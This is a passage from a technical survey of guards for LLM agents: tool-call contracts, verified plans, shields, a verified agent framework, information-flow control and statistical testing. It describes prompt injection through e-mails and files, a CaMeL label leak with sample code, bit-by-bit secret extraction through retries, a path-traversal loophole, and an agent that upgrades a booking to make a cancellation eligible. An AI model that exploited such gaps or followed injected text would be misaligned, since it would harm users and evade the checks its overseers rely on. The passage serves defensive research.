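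AgentDojo tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or search result that the agent reads. The contract blocks a call that changes something if the call's target, such as an e-mail recipient, came from a tool's output and isn't a legitimate target for the task. In replayed runs from 22 models, this cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, the researchers took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which don't exist for live requests. A version that learned its rules from the recorded attacks cut the rate to 1.7%, but the researchers tested it on those same attacks.

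ContrAgent reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed 71.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 72.6% without a defence. A filter that uses a language model to remove unneeded tools reduced the attack success rate further, to 6.84%, with the same task completion rate, but it took about 500 milliseconds per call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for ContrAgent. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some got the agent to write something harmful in its reply to the user, which no contract on tool calls can prevent.

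R-Judge contains 571 records of agent behaviour, and an evaluator has to decide which are unsafe. ContrAgent achieved an F1 score of 91.8%, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe records found. GPT-4o scored 74.4%, and human judges scored about 89%. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model with a memory of earlier cases, scored higher than all three.

In the fourth benchmark, τ²-bench, the requirements come from a policy document. The benchmark normally scores only the final state of the database, but Xiao and colleagues turned 37 rules from its policies into contracts and checked recorded runs against them. Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the field, but it completed no task four times without breaking a rule. Between 97% and 99% of its successful runs broke the same rule, which forbids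 the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 19% to 59% of tasks four times with no violation. Working backward from the database's safety would have produced this rule only if combining a message and a tool call in one turn could lead the code into a bad state.

### Checking a plan before the first call

A monitor that blocks a bad call may leave the agent stuck halfway through a task. In *SOTERIA* (2026), He, Desai and colleagues address this by having the model write a plan that a program verifies before any tool runs. Each tool has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. Separate policy rules cover the order of calls and the flow of data between them. For example, one rule requires a check for flown flights before every cancellation.

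The plan is a branching diagram of tool calls, so later calls can depend on earlier replies. In the shop, the plan would call check_policy, then continue to the refund if the answer is yes and stop if it is no. The verifier works forwards through the diagram and collects what is known at each step. Before every tool call, it uses Dafny, an automatic program verifier, to try to prove that these facts imply the tool's precondition. On the branch where the policy service returned yes, ok is true, so that part of the refund's precondition holds. The verifier also checks that the plan can't get stuck and that every path through it obeys the policy rules.

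He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks from an airline, a shop and a set of office and file-handling jobs. No run broke a rule, and success rates also rose. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 on the shop tasks, where its success rate rose from 46.5% with the best alternative to 90.4%.

The absence of violations comes from a runtime monitor, not from the verified plans. With plans but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini broke a rule in 20% of airline tasks and Gemini 3 Flash in 42%, partly because the agent can depart from its plan. Having no violations is also nearly guaranteed with the monitor, because it blocks calls using the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. The plans raise the success rate, but by an uncertain amount. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller budget for repairing plans, Soteria completed 50.8% of airline tasks and a rival monitor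 completed 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Soteria's preconditions have the same form as the weakest precondition in the refund example, but a language model drafted them from the tools' input types and descriptive comments instead of calculating them. People then checked them.

### Where the requirements come from

Other systems for supervising agents also begin with a rule that a person or a language model has written, though they differ in how they enforce it.

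*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks tool calls while the model is still generating them. Developers write its rules in a special-purpose language, and the rules can depend on the tools' records, such as who placed an order. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write rules from the policy text. A small model performed the same with these as with the hand-written rules, although the generated rules contained unnecessary checks.

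*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) gives language models a larger role. A user makes a security request in everyday language, and a language model writes both a program to judge the agent's actions and the conditions that program must satisfy. A verifier then proves that the program satisfies the conditions. The proof doesn't show that either matches the user's request, so the system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most plausible reading if nobody is there to answer. During operation, another language model extracts the program's inputs, and an error there can make even a correct program misjudge an action.

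Each rule in *AgentSpec* (2025) has a trigger, a set of conditions and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. Experts can write the rules from descriptions of known risks. In one test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote them instead, and for two of the three kinds of agent it was given some risky cases as examples.

Hazard analysis comes closest to derivation in spirit, because it starts from the losses that a system must avoid. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA, an established hazard-analysis method, to a safety-analysis tool that contains a language model. The method yields eight governing principles, and a machine-readable table links each of the tool's principles to the code that enforces it. The principles are already complete when they are linked to the code, so they are not calculated from it.

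| System | Who writes the requirement | What they start from |
|---|---|---|
| ContrAgent (Xiao and colleagues) | People, or a language model with human review | Instructions, policy documents, recorded traces |
| Soteria (He and colleagues) | A language model, with human correction | Policy text, tool types and comments |
| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | Developers; a language model in one test | Policy text |
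| VeriGuard (Miculicich and colleagues) | A language model, which may consult the user | A security request and a description of the agent |
| *AgentSpec* | Experts or a language model | Descriptions and examples of risks |
| Song's behaviour contracts | Business owners and engineers | What the business wants from the agent |

### Errors in turning policies into rules

All these systems depend on somebody translating prose into formal rules correctly. A monitor enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one.

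In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026), Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues measured the errors at each stage. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro on descriptions of three settings where robots work with people, and prepared the correct answers by hand.

- *Extracting requirements from the text:* 81.8% of the extracted requirements matched a correct one fully or partly, in the judgement of a second language model.
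- *Deciding which requirements the formal model can express:* 88.7% of decisions were right.
- *Translating requirements into formulas:* 95.8% of the formulas were syntactically correct, and 77.8% had the right meaning.

About 18% of the formulas therefore had valid syntax but expressed the wrong property, which a syntax check can't detect. The researchers gave each stage correct inputs to keep errors from accumulating, but in actual use they would accumulate. If errors in extraction and translation are independent, only about 0.818 × 0.778 = 64% of the resulting formulas would be right, even counting partial matches as successes.

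Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, asked 24 language models to write preconditions and postconditions for 40 small programs from prose descriptions. No model got every task right. The models did better on preconditions than on postconditions, which is encouraging here because a requirement on an agent's next call is a precondition of the tool. Adding automatically generated tests exposed wrong answers that had passed the hand-made ones. A wrong precondition can make an agent somewhat less useful by rejecting good inputs, or allow harm by accepting bad ones.

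The rules that o1 wrote for *AgentSpec* caught 95.56% of unseen risky cases for a household robot and 87.26% for an agent that runs code. They caught 62.5% of the self-driving cases, but there were only eight.

People make such mistakes as well. One policy in Kamath and colleagues' tests allows a refund only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. They describe their formula for this policy as faithful, but it accepts the original method or any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". The formula would therefore allow a refund to a stranger's gift card unless the refund tool makes its own check.

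A formula can also translate a policy rule accurately and still leave a loophole. In one of He and colleagues' airline tasks, an unsupervised agent upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, which the policy does not permit. Their eligibility formula is satisfied if any earlier lookup shows business class, so an agent could satisfy it by upgrading the booking and looking it up again before cancelling. The agent would still have to pass the separate check for flown flights. He and colleagues spent a few hours per benchmark writing and checking their 24, 33 and 41 formulas, and found wrong and missing rules when they audited the results.

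### Can a program compute the requirement from the code?

No published work appears to compute a language model's requirement automatically from the code that uses its output, though there is related research. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searches agents' code for loops that could repeat a costly action without limit, and lists other analyses that trace data flows, privileges and the effects of tools. These analyses look for faults in the surrounding system, whereas a derived requirement would restrict what the model may output. *LLMs and Fuzzing in Tandem* (2025) generates weakest preconditions for ordinary functions. A language model proposes a precondition, and *fuzzing*, which runs the function on many generated inputs, looks for cases where the proposal is wrong or stricter than necessary. Nobody seems to have applied this method to a function whose input comes from a model.

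The step looks small for the refund function because its input is a number, its code is two statements long, and the shop's property refers only to variables in the program. The step is harder for most agents, for four reasons.

*Nobody has written down the system-level property.* In He and colleagues' study, the airline's cancellation function cancels any booking it receives, and the conditions for cancelling exist only in a policy document. Without a system-level property, the weakest precondition requires only that the code finish, and every booking number satisfies it. Somebody has to state what must never happen to the airline's records, and doing so can introduce the translation errors described above. A few properties of the whole system would still be easier to check than dozens of rules about individual calls.

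*The tools have no model.* The refund calculation treats pay(amount) as a step that always succeeds and leaves the other variables alone. A real payment service might pay and then time out before the scaffold reaches r := r + amount. That leaves r too low, so if the agent tries again, it can pay twice while satisfying amount ≤ p − r. Soteria's proofs likewise assume that the tools behave as their contracts state, and the system aborts if a result violates a contract. Tools that run arbitrary commands are harder to write a requirement for, because the argument is itself a program and the requirement would have to distinguish safe programs from unsafe ones.

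*Many arguments are free text.* Suppose the property is that no customer receives false information about refunds, and the code calls send(message). The backward calculation yields the condition that the message contains no false information about refunds, which only repeats the property. Programs can compare amounts, dates and account numbers, but "false information" can't be defined in terms of characters, just as "pedestrian" can't be defined in terms of pixels. Xiao and colleagues leave such harms to a separate content check.

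*The scaffold runs in a loop.* It calls the model until the task is finished, and nobody knows beforehand how many calls that will take. Calculating backward through a loop requires an invariant that every round preserves. In the refund example, S itself is such an invariant, as long as the model meets its requirement. In general, someone has to find an invariant, and no method finds one in every case. Soteria avoids the problem by rejecting any plan that contains a cycle.

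Automatic derivation also differs from inferring a specification from the code alone. Prasetya and colleagues warn that specifications extracted from code may inherit its bugs. Suppose a programming error makes the refund function pay every amount twice. A tool that only summarises the code would record the double payment as intended behaviour. A calculation that starts from the shop's property would give the requirement 2 × amount ≤ p − r. The model could preserve the property by meeting that requirement, and a developer who reads it will want to know why it includes a factor of 2.

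## Can the surrounding code be built so that safety requires nothing of the model?

If the scaffold compares the amount with p − r before it pays, the shop no longer depends on the model to respect that limit. With the check added, the refund tool reads:

```
refund(amount):
    if ok and 0 < amount ≤ p − r:
        pay(amount);  r := r + amount
```

The safety property S is the same as before: r ≤ p and (r = 0 or ok). For a conditional statement, the weakest precondition covers both the case where the condition B is true and the case where it is false:

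wp(if B then T, S) = (B ⇒ wp(T, S)) and (¬B ⇒ S)

Here B is the check, and T is the payment and the update of r. When B is true, an approval exists and the amount fits the balance, so wp(T, S) is also true. When B is false, the tool does nothing, so S holds after the call only if it held before. B can be true only in a state where S holds, so the expression reduces to S, which does not depend on the amount. S holds at the start of a session and every call preserves it, whatever the model proposes. The weakest assumption about the model is therefore *true*, the condition that every possible output satisfies, so nothing about the model needs to be proved.

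"Whatever the model proposes" includes the text "NaN" as well as excessive amounts. Many programming languages read "NaN" as a special number for which every comparison is false. The check above rejects it, but a check written the other way round, "refuse if amount > p − r", lets it through. The total r then becomes NaN too, so the tool never refuses another refund.

The same construction works for other tools. Engineers calculate the weakest precondition of the tool's code, and the scaffold runs the code only when that condition is true. Such a guard blocks no safe call, because it tests exactly the derived requirement. Contracts on tool calls are also guards, but people choose their rules instead of calculating them. The scaffold must hold every value in the condition, so the construction doesn't work for a car whose software lacks the true distance to a cyclist. Not running the code must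 also be safe, as it is for a refund.

### When doing nothing is unsafe

A guard for a moving vehicle has to choose a safe action, not just refuse a dangerous one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents such guards for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The guard, called a *shield*, is a conventional program that either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

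One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. A guard that checked only one second ahead would let the learner open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could then overflow before the valve was allowed to close. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres.

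The researchers compute the shield by treating the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. They find all states from which the controller can stay safe forever, however the environment behaves, and the shield permits only actions certain to lead to one of these states. Each of these states has at least one permitted action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation in their coarse model of the environment. If the real tank behaves differently from the model, the guarantee no longer holds.

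Shielding during training can also make the learner less safe once the shield is removed. If the learner receives the reward for the shield's replacement action, training does not discourage it from choosing the unsafe one. The shield must then stay in place after training, because without it the controller is worse than the test results suggest.

### A framework proved safe for every output

Companies often build their agents on ready-made scaffolds called agent frameworks. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified a small one called PocketFlow. They used Dafny, the program verifier that Soteria also uses, and declared the language model as a procedure with a return type but no body, so Dafny has to allow for every value of that type. Verification researchers call this *havoc* semantics. Because the proof uses no facts about the model, it covers a badly trained model,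 a hostile one and one far more capable than any today.

The return type, Action, has four variants. When the framework handles them, the policy allows it to read files only inside a workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and run for only a fixed number of steps.

The proof relates a short specification M to a detailed implementation I. In both, an action a taken in state s produces an event e and a next state s′. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step, and a rejected action produces an event with no effect. The theorem has two assumptions:

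- *The specification is safe.* Every step of M satisfies its policy, for every sequence of actions.
- *The implementation refines the specification.* The starting states correspond. From corresponding states, M can match each step of I using the same action, with a corresponding event and next state. If M's step satisfies its policy, the matching step of I satisfies its own.

Every step of I therefore satisfies the policy, whichever model chooses the actions. To see why, take any run of I and build the matching run of M, step by step, from the same actions. Every step of M satisfies the policy, so the matching step of I does too. This works for any list of actions, so the proof assumes nothing about the model that chooses them.

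Dafny checked the proof and compiled the verified code into Python. The result still depends on the compiler, the small piece of code that turns the model's text into an Action, and the accuracy of the formal description. Moon and Varshney leave concurrency out of that description, and it could make the refund check fail. If two sessions handle the same purchase when $40 remains, both can pass the check before either updates r, and the shop pays $80.

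### Effects that bypass the interface

A theorem about events in a model limits effects in the world only if every external effect available to the agent passes through the typed actions and appears as an event in the model. Moon and Varshney call this condition *effect exclusivity*. It fails if the agent can also call Python directly, open a network connection or exploit an operating system bug. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, which restricts the whole process from outside.

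A tool that is too general weakens the guarantee even when effect exclusivity holds. If the approved list includes a command shell, the framework can prove that the agent called only approved tools even if the agent used the shell to delete the customer database. The guarantee's strength therefore depends on how narrow an interface the developers choose. In the shop, even the reply to the customer is an external effect. If the model has access to a valid discount code, it can include the code in a reply and cost the shop money without calling the refund tool.

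### How a specification can pass and prove nothing

Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs. A model that sees the code may describe what the code already does, so the model that wrote the safety property did not see the code. Each specification then had to be valid Dafny, and verification had to fail both when the proof was stripped of its content and when it contained a planted error.

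They tried the method on an agent that may read only documents on an approved list. Their template for safety properties had fields for tool calls and approved tools, but none for documents. Without access to the code, the model treated reading a document as a tool call, which gave a meaningful property under the wrong names. For comparison, the researchers repeated the step with the code visible. This time the model recognised that documents are not tool calls, and it left the list of tool calls empty. The property was

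for every call c in tool_calls, c is in allowed_tools

When tool_calls is always empty, the specification is true of any agent, including one that reads every document in the company. It passed all three tests, and Dafny proved it. Moon and Varshney propose another test, to check that the lists in a property can contain something.

A rule can also be too weak without being empty. In the published theorem, the workspace rule tests whether a file's path starts with the workspace's name. The path /work/../private/keys starts with /work but leads out of that folder, so the rule protects private files only if something resolves the path before the test. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a file guard that resolves paths first, including links that point elsewhere.

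### Guarding where a value came from

Suppose an agent pays invoices that arrive by e-mail, and an attacker sends one with a different account number. A $40 payment to the attacker is as well formed as a $40 payment to the supplier. The two differ in where the account number came from. *Information-flow control* tracks this by labeling every value, for example as "secret" or "untrusted". A value computed from others takes on all their labels, and a tool can reject arguments with the wrong label.

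Researchers want this to guarantee *noninterference*, which means that if two runs start with inputs that differ only in their secrets, someone who sees only the public outputs cannot tell the runs apart. For untrusted data, it means that an attacker who changes the untrusted inputs cannot change any trusted output. Alpern and Schneider define safety and liveness as properties of single traces, so noninterference, which compares two runs, is neither. Label tracking enforces a stricter condition that a scaffold can check on each run.

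CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines labels with two language models. One writes a program from the user's request without seeing untrusted data. The other extracts values from e-mails and web pages but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks a policy before each tool call. An instruction hidden in an e-mail cannot add a step to the program, because the program is written before the e-mail is read. The policy is meant to keep values from the e-mail out of sensitive tool arguments.

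Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. One of them works essentially like this:

```
tmp := true;  rich := true
if balance > threshold:  tmp := false
if tmp:  rich := false
if rich:  send_email(...)
```

If the secret balance is above the threshold, tmp becomes false and takes on the label "secret". The third line then does nothing, so rich stays true and keeps its public label. The e-mail goes out, and the recipient learns that the balance is high. CaMeL also retries blocked programs in an outer loop that doesn't track labels. Whether a program was blocked can depend on a secret, so an attacker could use repeated attempts to extract the whole balance, one bit at a time.

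Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language, to rule out such mistakes. Its programs can query a model, branch or clear a conversation, and run code the model writes. Every value and every conversation has a label, such as secret or public. Generated code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it, so a model that has read a secret can produce only results labelled secret. The interpreter halts any program that tries to write to a public conversation inside a conditional branch that depends on a secret.

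Language models answer at random and programs may halt early, so the noninterference theorem compares probabilities. If a program always finishes, changing the secrets leaves the distribution of public outputs exactly the same. Otherwise the two distributions can differ by at most

(d₁ + d₂) / 2

where d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that each run fails to finish. The difference is measured as half the sum of the changes in probability over all public results. If d₁ is 2% and d₂ is 4%, those changes add up to at most 6 percentage points. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean. The theorem applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model, which leaves little room for the implementation to differ from what they proved.

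The theorem assumes nothing about what the model writes, but it does assume that each response depends only on the conversation sent to the model. If the service kept information from one conversation and used it in another, a secret could pass between them without a label. The requirement on the model is therefore slightly stronger than *true*, but it concerns how the provider runs the service, not how the model behaves. People must also label the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

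### What the guards cost in completed tasks

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) argues that full noninterference is too strict for most agents, because it would essentially forbid calling any tool with public effects after a tool that may have read a secret. The paper's system, FIDES, blocks direct copying of secrets but allows an observer to learn something from which tools the agent calls. It also keeps untrusted text out of the main conversation by storing it in variables that the planning model can pass on without reading.

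Even these weaker guards block many legitimate tasks. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that writes its whole plan before it acts, and reports a similar loss. The table compares results on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, with the policy checks off and on.

| System | Tasks | Completed without checks | Completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
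| FIDES with GPT-4o (Costa and colleagues) | Banking | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2 (rerun by Garby and colleagues) | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| *SPA* | Average of all fields | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Typed scaffold with Claude Opus 4.7, under forced attack (Zhou and colleagues) | Slack | 71.2% | 47.8% |

Turning on the checks lowers FIDES's score less than the ordinary agent's, but FIDES starts from a lower score because the model often mishandles the variables.

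The benefit of the checks depends on how much one trusts the model and the design around it. In *SPA*, only four attacks succeeded against the planned agent without checks, and the checks stopped all four but reduced task completion by 24 percentage points. All the models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted every standard attack without any policy. The researchers then simulated a worst case by making the part of the agent that reads an attacker's text follow the instructions in that text. In this test, 42% of the attacks on the Opus 4.7 agent succeeded without the policy, and none of the 735 succeeded with it. This test is much closer to the havoc assumption than a benchmark of fixed attacks, which future attackers have no reason to limit themselves to.

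Most of the lost tasks require the agent to act on what it reads, as when a user asks it to pay the bill in a file. Costa and colleagues put 44% of the banking tasks in this group. The label shows that the file is untrusted but not whether the bill is genuine, so the guard blocks both genuine and forged bills. Costa and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to let the planning model see a yes-or-no answer about the untrusted text, such as whether an e-mail asks for a meeting. An attacker can't put an instruction in a yes-or-no answer but can still change the answer.

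Labels also accumulate. Once an agent has read something sensitive, everything it does afterwards may carry the label. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this on thousands of artificial tasks, without a language model. They measured the share of tool calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one. Dividing the work among more agents, linking agents directly and confining sensitive tools to a few agents each lowered this share. But even an ideal layout left some loss, and they conclude that systems also need ways to remove labels. *APPA* (2026) uses a guided recovery after a violation instead of aborting. It reports that agents still completed 64% to 91% of tasks, with no successful attack in 1,320 guarded episodes under the policies it tested.

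In the LLMbda calculus, a program can remove the label "untrusted" from a value by *endorsing* it. Garby and colleagues' agent lets the model write endorsements into its plan before it sees any outside data. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share CaMeL completed with checks on, although the margins of error are wide because the benchmark has only 16 banking tasks. With another model, Qwen3.7-plus, forbidding endorsements lowered the completion rate from 75% to 62.5%.

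Across three models, attacks on the agent succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. With endorsement, safety again depends on the model, which must judge which untrusted data is safe to act on. Garby and colleagues prove that even a reckless endorsement cannot leak secrets, so this requirement concerns only harm from untrusted data.

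Guards interfere much less with useful work when few legitimate tasks need what they forbid. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) protected only files marked as classified. The agent's main model, which they treat as a possible attacker, writes programs that can process these files but cannot reveal their contents to the model. A separate, trusted model summarises the files, and the user sees the result. No secret reached the agent's output in 131 trials each with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, and the agents completed 99.2% and 90.0% of their tasks. Without the protection, secrets leaked in two trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 11 with MiniMax M2.5.

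### Stricter code or a stricter requirement

Let W be the set of outputs that are safe to carry out in the current state, and K the set that the scaffold actually carries out. The requirement on the model is then

output ∉ K or output ∈ W

If K lies inside W, every output satisfies this and the requirement is *true*. However, the scaffold then unnecessarily blocks any safe outputs outside K. With the shop's refund check, K equals W, so the scaffold blocks no safe outputs. This is possible only because the scaffold can compute W.

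Suppose instead that another department handled the earlier refunds on a $100 purchase, and the scaffold can't read their total r. It knows only that the department never refunds more than $60. The model may be able to work out r from the customer's letters. For one further refund, the shop has these options:

| The scaffold pays | The model must ensure | Refunds within the balance that the scaffold blocks |
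|---|---|---|
| up to $100 | amount ≤ 100 − r | none |
| up to $60 | amount ≤ 100 − r, if r is above $40 | those above $60 |
| up to $40 | nothing | those above $40 |
| up to 100 − r, once it can read r | nothing | none |

As long as the scaffold can't read r, the shop can relax the requirement on the model only by turning away customers with valid claims. Connecting the scaffold to the other department's records removes this conflict. Information-flow guards also lack the information they need. They track where a bill came from but can't check whether it is genuine, so they either block all such bills or rely on the model's judgement. With a list of known suppliers and their account numbers, the scaffold could check many bills without the model.

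### What a guard cannot supply

A scaffold that blocks every action is safe. Moon and Varshney's theorem holds for any model output, even if the model never proposes anything useful, so it cannot show that a valid claim is ever paid. Paying valid claims is a liveness property, and it depends on the model proposing the right refund, unless conventional code can calculate the refund, in which case the shop doesn't need the model for it. The refunds that go through may also be wrong. A model that refunds every purchase in full, whether or not the item was damaged, satisfies r ≤ p but would put the shop out of business.

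The surrounding code also can't guarantee truthfulness, but for a different reason. For a message to a customer, W is the set of messages that don't mislead, and no scaffold can compute it. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and deception from their guarantee, and Odersky and colleagues exclude wrong answers from theirs. Costa and colleagues describe an attack that needs no forbidden tool call, in which an e-mail contains an instruction to return an empty summary and the user receives one.

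The shop could still make K small enough to check by letting the model choose only among replies its staff have written. The model could then not invent a policy, but it could send a customer a true statement about a kind of purchase the customer had not made. The shop would also lose the ability to answer questions its staff had not foreseen, which is a large part of the reason to use a language model.

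## How can a trained network be shown to meet its requirement?

A shop whose scaffold can't read the earlier refunds has to rely on the model to keep each amount within the balance. That condition is the second premise of the assume-guarantee rule, ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, and someone has to show that it holds for the particular network in use. There are four ways to do this.

| Route | What success establishes | What the conclusion depends on |
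|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | No violation for any input in a defined set, or a proven limit on its probability | The set includes every input that occurs in use |
| Statistical testing | A violation rate below some limit, with a stated confidence | The trials are independent and resemble use |
| Runtime monitoring | The violations it catches do no harm | The monitor recognises violations, and a safe fallback exists |
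| Training | Nothing by itself, but it makes the other routes more likely to succeed | The training carries over to new cases |

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the situations they cover. Empirical guarantees cover only tested inputs, distributional guarantees cover an assumed distribution of inputs, and universal guarantees cover everything the model could output. They argue that no method that works on the model itself provides a universal guarantee, because each relies on something the model has learned.

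### Proving the requirement

A neural-network verifier tries to prove that every input in a given set leads to an output that meets a given condition. This works best when the network is small and takes only a few numbers as input. TaxiNet was too large, and nobody could define the set of images that a taxiway camera might produce. Both obstacles are worse for foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind most current AI products, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026).

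Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, prove something narrower about language models: bounds on the probability that the reply to one given prompt satisfies a property. A language model writes in short pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. BEAVER explores the resulting tree of replies, always continuing with the most probable unresolved branch, and a separate program checks each finished reply. At any moment:

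- the lower bound is the total probability of the finished replies that satisfy the property;
- the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the finished replies that violate it.

Suppose the customer's balance is $40, and BEAVER has found the replies "$35" with probability 0.90, "$40" with 0.06 and "$60" with 0.03. The other 0.01 is unexplored, so the model meets its requirement on this prompt with a probability between 0.96 and 0.97. These bounds are certain, because BEAVER reads the probabilities from the model instead of estimating them from samples.

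Wadhwa and colleagues applied the method to five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They checked for leaked e-mail addresses in replies of up to 16 tokens, and for insecure code and toxic text in replies of up to 32. Each code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes. They counted a prompt as safe if the reply had a probability of at least 0.9 of satisfying the property, and as risky if the probability was lower. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, the method classified 54 prompts as safe and 103 as risky, and could not decide 143.

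A derived requirement may be much stricter than the 10% that Wadhwa and colleagues allowed. A limit of 2 violations in 10,000 is 500 times lower. On the toxicity prompts, the two bounds for Qwen3-4B were 22 percentage points apart on average, which is far too wide to confirm such a limit. The tree also grows rapidly with reply length, so the method can't handle whole agent sessions. It suits a refund amount, which is only a few tokens long, but the proof would cover only one customer's letter.

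### How many trials a low failure rate needs

When a proof is out of reach, engineers can count failures. Take Pai's limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that p is at most 0.0002, this chance must be no more than 5% when p is 0.0002:

(1 − 0.0002)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9998 ≈ 14,978

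The number of failure-free trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the permitted failure rate, which gives 15,000. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 23,700, and allowing two raises it to about 31,500. Testers have to choose the number of trials beforehand, because a tester who extends the test after every failure will eventually pass some networks that should fail.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives confidence limits for any number of failures. Their version splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit, so it needs about 18,400 failure-free trials. They point out that when harmful replies are rare, sampling usually finds none, and the lower limit is then zero. Their own algorithm searches for harmful replies and adds up their probabilities. The sum is a lower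 limit that holds with certainty, which can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

A network's failure rate must be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A network that fails once in 10,000 trials fails half as often as the limit allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 14,978 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its failure rate would have to be about 7 in a million.

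The testers also have to count each approach to a sign as one trial, because Pai's limit is per approach. At two signs per four-hour flight, 15,000 approaches would take 30,000 flight hours. Testers who counted images would reach 15,000 much sooner, but at 12 images per approach, those would come from only 1,250 approaches. If the network either succeeds on every image from an approach or fails on every one, a perfect record on the 15,000 images supports a limit no lower than 24 in 10,000.

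### Why a closed loop breaks the arithmetic

Testers often present recorded images or prompts one at a time, but in operation each output changes the next input. For example, a steering command moves the aircraft, and a refund changes the balance. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists estimating failure rates from such dependent runs as an open problem for language-model agents.

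A taxiing aircraft's network might misjudge 1 image in 10,000 near the centre line but 1 in 100 near the edge. Recordings of normal taxiing come almost entirely from the centre, so the measured error rate would be close to 1 in 10,000. If one error sends the aircraft to the edge, where it stays for 50 images, the chance of another error in that time is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, compared with the 0.5% calculated from the measured rate.

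One way to bound the safety of a long run is to multiply the bounds for its individual steps. If each turn of a conversation is safe with probability at least p, then all k turns are safe with probability at least pᵏ. This is valid only if p holds in the worst situation the conversation could reach, and an average over test prompts does not establish this. The bound also shrinks quickly, so 99.9% per turn gives 95% for 50 turns and 61% for 500. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to tighten the bound by using regularities in how conversations develop.

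Testers can avoid the multiplication by treating a whole run as one trial. Errors within a run may then depend on each other in any way, since the run counts once. The runs themselves must still be independent, which they aren't if they all took place in the same morning's glare. Attackers deliberately break this assumption by resending any message that works.

### Certificates and the inputs they assume

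*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses whole conversations as trials. Its system, C³LLM, covers 68 harmful goals in cybercrime and in chemistry and biology. For each goal, it has 100 related but less harmful questions, and it links those with similar meanings in a graph. It then draws conversations at random in several ways. One method picks unrelated questions and sometimes adds a *jailbreak*, text designed to get round the model's refusals. Others follow paths through the graph. An adaptive version tends to move closer to the goal when the model answers and further away when it refuses. Another language model judges whether any reply is catastrophic.

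Each estimate used 50 conversations. Even with no failures, the upper limit is 7.1%, over 350 times the 2 in 10,000 in Pai's example. A sample of this size can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but it is too small to show that a model is very safe. For DeepSeek-R1, the median lower limit in the cybercrime scenarios was 72% with random questions and jailbreaks. For Claude Sonnet 4, the median interval was 2.8% to 20.5% with random questions and jailbreaks, and 19.5% to 46.7% with the adaptive method. Neither interval measures the risk from the model's actual users, who choose their questions differently.

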